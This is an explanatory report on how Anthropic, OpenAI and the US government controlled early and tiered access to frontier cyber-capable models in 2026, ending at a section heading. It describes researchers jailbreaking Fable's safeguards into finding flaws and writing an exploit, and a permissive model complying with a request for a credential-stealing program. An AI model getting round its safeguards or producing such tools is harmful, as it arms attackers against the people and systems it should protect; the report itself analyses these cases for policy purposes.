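# Early Access to Frontier AI Models: Who Decides, Who Benefits and Who Is Left Out

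## What is early access to a frontier model?

Early access to a frontier AI model means that selected parties can use the model before the general public, or instead of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models and normally sell access to anyone who opens an account. From April 2026, both companies repeatedly withheld their newest models from general sale, mainly because the models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected companies and agencies could use them, while everyone else waited or used a more restricted version.

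Early access gives the chosen parties different advantages in different cases. Sometimes they only get the model sooner. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, but it expected wider availability within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Partners who received Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic in April got a stronger model than anyone else could buy. In other cases, the model is about as capable as the public one but has looser safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or redirect dangerous requests. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to beat that model on every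 cyber test.

Early access is also different from testing inside a company. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model. This was six weeks before the announcement and followed a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Internal use also gives a head start, but only to the developer. The distinction is not sharp, since some partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

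Open-weight release is at the other end of the range. The developer publishes the model's parameters (its "weights") for anyone to download and run, and cannot recall them as it could close an early-access programme. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that the developer can then no longer monitor downloaded copies, limit their rate of use, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing.

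### From fully closed to fully open

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) borrows a six-level scale of AI release from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It calls the common framing of release as a choice between open and closed a false dichotomy.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement, at most | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
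| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions over a period | Whether the next stage happens | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Type requests and read answers | Users, uses, filters | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Build their own programs on the model | Users, uses, filters, volume | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter their own copy | Almost nothing, once copies are out | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The same, with training data and code | Nothing | BLOOM |

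Hosted, cloud and downloadable models can each be public or "gated", meaning that the developer chooses who can use them. In 2026, companies mostly gave early access as gated use through a hosted service or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Gating is a weak control on downloadable models. Solaiman gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its makers began offering hosted access.

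Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, object that a single scale from closed to open suggests that benefits and risks rise evenly as models become more open, which they say little evidence supports. They divide access into which part of a model a developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. Early access is mainly a decision about who the recipient is.

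Structured access means offering a model through an interface that the developer controls, so that the developer can monitor, limit and revoke its use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares it to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. Users get the tool without the information needed to copy or rebuild it. Shevlane prefers this to simply publishing less, partly because incomplete instructions for a dual-use technology, one that can serve both ordinary work and serious harm, leave readers knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers could be offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and use the chatbot without restriction.

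Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more people or with more capability each time. Tiered access means giving different users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are and what they do. In an example from OpenAI's May 2026 post, a user asks for a working exploit for an already published flaw in web software. The public GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help detect the flaw instead. The same model under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When the user asks to run the exploit against a live target, the Trusted Access version also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it. Anthropic has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, and under the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* the company may narrow or withdraw any access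 it grants.

### Who gets models early, and why

Governments want to see a model before release to judge how it could affect national security. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework in the United States under which federal agencies may examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release.

Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test whether a model is safe and secure. Their access has to be deep enough to find problems, but nobody has settled how deep that is. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to provide "appropriate access" without defining it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies, to look for risks such as cyberattack, loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction.

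Defenders are the security teams, network operators and open-source maintainers who look after software and infrastructure. They receive a model so that they can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker with a similar model finds them. Giving defenders more capable models than likely attackers have, or earlier access to them, is called differential access.

RUSI lists only those three communities, but commercial customers are a fourth, and they were involved early. Shevlane notes that when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to approved users in 2020, it was motivated partly by commercial interests and partly by fear of mass-produced disinformation. Commercial customers want to work faster or build products ahead of rivals, and the developer wants revenue. By 2026, early access had become more valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the US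 government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives members access to models before their public release, as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

One company can belong to several of these groups. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined Anthropic's April programme as defenders, and all three also sell security products. Anthropic's terms limited the partners to cybersecurity work, which is a security vendor's core business.

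### The life of a software flaw

Whether early access protects anyone depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method or program for doing so. Many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

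In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a well-meaning finder reports a software flaw privately to whoever maintains the software and publishes the details after an agreed time. The maintainer has to check the report, judge how serious the flaw is and write a fix, or "patch". For flaws still unfixed in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but others can use it later to confirm what the company knew at the time.

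A patch protects nobody until people install it. Installing it can mean updating many separate machines, and in the meantime network operators can only limit attacks, for instance by filtering suspicious traffic. Publishing a description of a flaw also helps attackers, who can use it as a starting point for an exploit, as OpenAI's demonstration did.

Attackers may exploit a flaw at any point in this sequence, from before any defender knows of it to years after the patch, on machines whose owners never updated. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers do not know about or have not yet fixed, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The phrase "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's announcement therefore does not mean that thousands of attacks are under way.

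A better model speeds up these steps unequally. Two months into its programme, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching what the models found, though many partners were by then also using Mythos Preview to write patches. Attackers don't need to do any of those three things. In a joint report cited by the news site CyberScoop, three security organisations (the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP) said they expected attackers with AI to outpace patching in the near term and overwhelm many organisations.

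### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version and withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to concern that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

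OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy.

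We can't tell from the evidence whether the delay prevented any misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no sign of anyone carrying it out, though they conceded that states and skilled criminals would not show up there. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that this made the withholding moot. Shevlane adds that GPT-2 was never structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless work, and OpenAI had no control over a copy once someone had downloaded it.

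### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available and would instead offer it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. RUSI sees this more as the consolidation of a business model that began with GPT-2 than as a break with the past. That is fair as to method, but the stakes had changed. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic's model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. GPT-2's partners received a model to study and report on, while Glasswing's partners could use theirs on their own systems, at a listed price once their free credits ran out, which gave them something their competitors lacked. Anthropic also set no timetable for general release. It said that it hoped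 to offer models of this class widely once it had good enough safeguards, and in June it put one, Fable 5, on general sale with filters that diverted risky requests to an older model.

No law required the company to do any of this, and according to the system card, the decision did not follow from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written commitments on dangerous capabilities. The blogger thezvi, who approved of the restraint, wrote in *Claude Mythos* that "we" could later decide on wider access, then asked who counted as "we".

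A developer that chooses who may use a frontier model early also decides who is protected, who competes on better terms and who can check its claims about the model, so the choice affects more people than a company's choice of customers usually does. A hospital's protection, for example, depends on whether its software suppliers have early access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) found security vendors scrambling for access in an industry where talent, data and infrastructure used to determine who led. The developer gains as well. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held exploits for almost every well-known software project.

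Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power, and replied that giving everyone the technology would not solve the problem. Open release lets people use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it. For people to have a collective say, a government or some independent body outside the company has to set the rules. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already suggested such a body, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who receives a model early. One reason was that auditors who get their access from the developer may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

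## How do the companies choose who gets in?

No such board existed in April 2026, so Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview itself. OpenAI was already vetting people differently, mostly by checking who they were. Both companies now publish rules for applicants. The rules are fairly precise about the lower levels of access, but leave much more to the companies' judgement at the levels where the model will do the most dangerous work.

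### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven outside partners on 7 April. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make devices or chips (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), and three sell network or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers could target worldwide. That explains why Microsoft is on the list, but an outsider could not use it to work out who else should qualify. The announcement gave companies no way to apply, and only maintainers of open-source software could do so, through a separate programme. Partners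 could reach the model through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so at least three of the eleven were already doing business with Anthropic.

Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected this to include penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether the attack works. It promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, to help software maintainers deal with the flaws found.

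The partners were to share information with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. But the partners' agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* said that partners had asked for the original protections. According to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters, the new terms let partners reveal that they belonged to Glasswing and pass findings, tools and code to regulators, industry bodies and the public, all at their own discretion.

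On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Before receiving access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it made the estimate. These criteria come close to an admission test, and they favour suppliers whose software runs in many places over a single hospital. That is defensible if the aim is to protect the most people while giving access to the fewest organisations.

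Axios reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access, so they evidently thought it could be persuaded. Anthropic also acknowledged that the programme, Glasswing, was far too small. It had about 200 members, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

### Fable and Mythos

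On 9 June, Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members, which it described as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told. The classifiers also check for distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity classifiers.

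This made exclusion much narrower. Programmers outside Glasswing now had the same help with ordinary code as those inside it, but security researchers outside still did not have the same help with their work. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered a switch to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers all users, and malware analysts would run into the filters far more often.

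The split also makes the vetting only as effective as Fable's classifiers, because anyone who gets past them has much of what Mythos users have without an identity check. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. The US government then forced Anthropic to suspend both models for a time, but the company kept the two-version arrangement when the models returned.

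In August Anthropic added a way for enterprise customers to benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. A product called Claude Security uses the model to scan their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch can't ask for an exploit. A list of flaws would still help an attacker, so it matters that the product is for scanning code the customer owns.

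Versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. It attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic charges at least $8 for every million tokens a customer sends and $40 for every million the model generates, about a third of the April price.

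The way in changed on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest of the programme's three tiers. Anthropic sets different conditions for each:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as malware analysis and responding to attacks. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
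- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks and exploit development, for organisations only, with up to 75 users. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. Smaller firms can instead show, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target for a decision.

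An independent bug hunter with a paid subscription can therefore apply for a class of model that only about 50 organisations had in April. They would have more safeguards on their access than a Specialized user. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and a few other uses.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. According to the software developer Willison (2026), individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. On 14 April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and offered users at the highest levels a new, more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting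 what models can do towards checking who uses them.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks so that small defenders could get access as well as large ones.

By May the programme had three levels: the public GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work. These levels explain the different answers in OpenAI's example of the web software flaw. OpenAI said Trusted Access would still block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use a login method that resists phishing, since a criminal who stole an account would gain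 the same abilities. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

The two companies set different access rules for models of similar strength. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Anyone could buy GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, but only Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that capability alone did not determine either company's policy.

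OpenAI brought its vetted access under the name Daybreak, and in August it divided this into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for those who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them. To measure the difference, it gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each completed:

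| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers only advanced requests of this kind, so the 2.0% does not measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence. For almost all offensive work, though, users need access to Red. One sample request was for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the cookies in a Chrome browser. Thieves use such programs to take over people's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three refused. The request contained no sign that anyone had authorised the work, so the only evidence of good faith was that OpenAI had approved the account.

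By November, the rules had become more restrictive at the top. Red organisations need a further approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and only Red users get fewer refusals from Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest general models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that some have Red "as an exception". They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. OpenAI may still turn them down after weighing their identity, risk, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because no identity check can settle the last of these, OpenAI has to make the kind of judgement it said in April it wanted to avoid, which is likely to favour applicants who are already well known.

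Daybreak members may not pass their access on to customers. Security companies that want to build products with it must join the separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI launched in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). They fill in an interest form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. Anthropic also requires separate approval for each service or product a member offers customers, and does not yet accept products that let customers instruct the model directly.

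### Vetted access for biology

Both companies have built similar programmes for biology, where knowledge that helps to design a treatment can also help to make a weapon. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Through a second route, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can apply to use OpenAI's general models for research that fits their institutional mission. They must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model.

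The biology terms are in some ways stricter than the published cyber rules. An institution must name someone to watch for misuse by its own staff, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects any misuse. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

Anthropic moved more slowly. Its *Expanding support for scientists* explains that in late August Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so most scientists had to use weaker models. The company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had just enrolled its first participants. The programme was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), but by version 5.2 researchers could apply. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a security company in the Cyber Verification Program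 is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

### The cyber programmes compared

The table compares Glasswing as it stood in spring with the rules that applied to the two later programmes in November and December 2026.

| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Importance of the partner's software; unlisted security conditions | Detailed evidence for Red Team Access, broader conditions for Specialized | Four broad factors; detailed login rules for individuals |
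| Way in | Chosen by Anthropic; application route for open-source maintainers | Open application | Open application; extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Reasons for refusal | None published | Five in October, none by December | None published |
| Appeal | None published | None, but a new application after seven days | None published |
| Monitoring | 30-day storage of all traffic from Mythos 5 onwards | Data retention and human review of flagged use, with some exemptions | Monitoring by OpenAI; no automatic right to have data deleted at once |
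| Price | Free credits, then $25 in and $125 out per million tokens | $8 in and $40 out for Mythos 5.2 | Paid plan for individuals; no price in the access rules |
| Duty to share findings | Between partners, as far as they are able | None published | None published |

Anthropic's rules are more useful to applicants, who can see which certificates to collect before applying for Red Team Access. In October Anthropic also listed the considerations that might count against an organisation, including a main business that has little to do with defence and an identity that Anthropic could not confirm. It considered the legal environment in which an organisation works, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access, and was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. A competent and honest security company could therefore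 meet every technical condition and still be refused because of its country. By December Anthropic had removed the list from the page, so rejected applicants can no longer consult it there, though Anthropic may well still apply the same considerations.

Neither company's published rules give rejected applicants a right to an explanation or an independent review. People who already have access get more help. Fintable (2026) published an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team pointed an applicant to a form for reporting permitted work that the filters had wrongly blocked. OpenAI sends such complaints to its ordinary support service. The rules also contain no figures for how many organisations have applied or been rejected, so outsiders can't check whether the criteria work as described.

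The lack of a duty to share matters for public safety because, under the published rules, a member that finds a flaw in widely used open-source software doesn't have to tell the maintainer. The signed agreements may require more, or they may restrict sharing, as Glasswing's did at first.

### Why the companies decide for themselves

Anthropic chose the partners itself mainly because time was short. It expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and some might release them without safeguards. In early June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. Setting up an outside body to choose the partners would have used up much of their intended head start.

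Some people with no stake in Glasswing accepted this. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but thought the caution justified here. He cited people outside Anthropic, the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, who had recently seen AI-written vulnerability reports go from mostly worthless to often very good. That is a strong argument for holding the model back, but not for giving it to JPMorganChase before another bank or for letting Anthropic decide.

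The companies also had commercial reasons. Axios pointed out that selective access let them keep hacking tools away from criminals while earning money from their strongest models, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing. A company in that position has an incentive to admit large customers and useful partners, even if it sincerely wants to protect the public. The published criteria are too loose to show which motive decided a close case.

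The main objection to the arrangement is that it lets a private company decide who gets a strategic resource. By withholding Mythos, Anthropic also decided who could prepare for attacks by similar models, under criteria that nobody outside the company had agreed to. Even under a rule such as "defenders first", someone must decide which defenders count. An American company will naturally think first of the infrastructure its own customers use, while a citizen of a smaller country might put the national cybersecurity agency first. OpenAI's identity checks avoid some of these choices at the lower access levels, where almost any genuine defender can qualify, but the company still has to make them for Red and GPT-6 Cyber.

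The argument from urgency was strongest in April, when Anthropic had a new and dangerous model and no procedure to follow. It is weaker for programmes more than six months old, because publishing reasons for refusal or offering an appeal would not delay anyone's access. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run work on this scale. The US government is the outside party that has since joined Anthropic's most sensitive decisions, and it has its own security interests and is not accountable to foreign applicants.

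## How did the US government come to share that choice?

When Anthropic picked its first Glasswing partners in April 2026, it did not need government approval for the list. By mid-July, reporters were writing that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's consent before giving partners a new model. In between, without any new law from Congress, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary procedure, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market, and White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back a third model.

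The administration began by removing rules, including, according to Semafor, Biden-era requirements for safety reviews of frontier models. It changed course after Mythos Preview. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating with the White House. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the companies felt they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

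### What the order set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, covers the release of frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the president's National Cyber Director. Only cyber capabilities count, so the procedure would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking.

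A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The public usually gets the model after these partners do, and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

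The developer also works with the government to select those trusted partners. The order does not define the term, list selection criteria or establish what happens if a company and officials disagree about whether to include a partner. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A separate section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help covered models reach operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", where appropriate. Most of the partners Anthropic named in April were far larger than these operators.

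Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A standard clause near the end of the order adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

The drafts went further than the final version. In May, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed reports that the government might ask for models 90 days before release, partly so that the Pentagon could secure its own systems. That period was later cut to 30 days. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the clause ruling out a mandate was also a late addition. The shorter period mattered commercially because a 90-day review could have lasted about as long as a model stayed current. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and had replaced it with version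 5.1 by September.

### The June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department intervened under a different law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after launching them.

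The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. By the end of the month, Anthropic had tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the exploit, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

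Anthropic ran those tests itself and had reason to play the problem down. But it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company added a new filter. The government has not published its own account. A short suspension might still have been reasonable, since officials who had just heard of a jailbreak could not know how much it unlocked. That argument weakens after a few days of testing, and the suspension lasted more than two weeks.

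The legal basis was new as well. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the letter to two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities gave this risk some basis in the public record. But the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested otherwise and a bill to give it that power was still before Congress. It also applied a rule about particular countries to all foreigners worldwide.

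Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore never resolved whether the department had the powers it used.

Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits it wanted on military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department often sends private letters requiring licences, but had never sent one this broad, and that it was unclear why only Anthropic's models were affected. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber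 that rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no comparable reaction. Part of the reason may be that only vetted users could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, while anyone could buy Fable 5. However, the directive also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to Glasswing's members.

### Government-approved customers

Three days later, on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards. According to Axios,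 the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol the next day to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, and Fortune (2026) reports that customers needed government clearance. According to Axios, OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

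In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some building blocks for an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged it below the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy. The case for delay was that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, as OpenAI conceded.

Also on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions would get it back, but it was unclear which ones. Glasswing had included about twice as many. In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, but Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what the company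 had been required to do. Fable 5 stayed off the market, so officials had let the version with fewer safeguards return first. That makes sense only if they trusted a list of approved users more than Anthropic's filters.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government research. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. CAISI had evaluated it in the meantime, and OpenAI had sent engineers to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026).

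| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations | Approved companies |
| 9 July | General public | Approved US organisations | General public |

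### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

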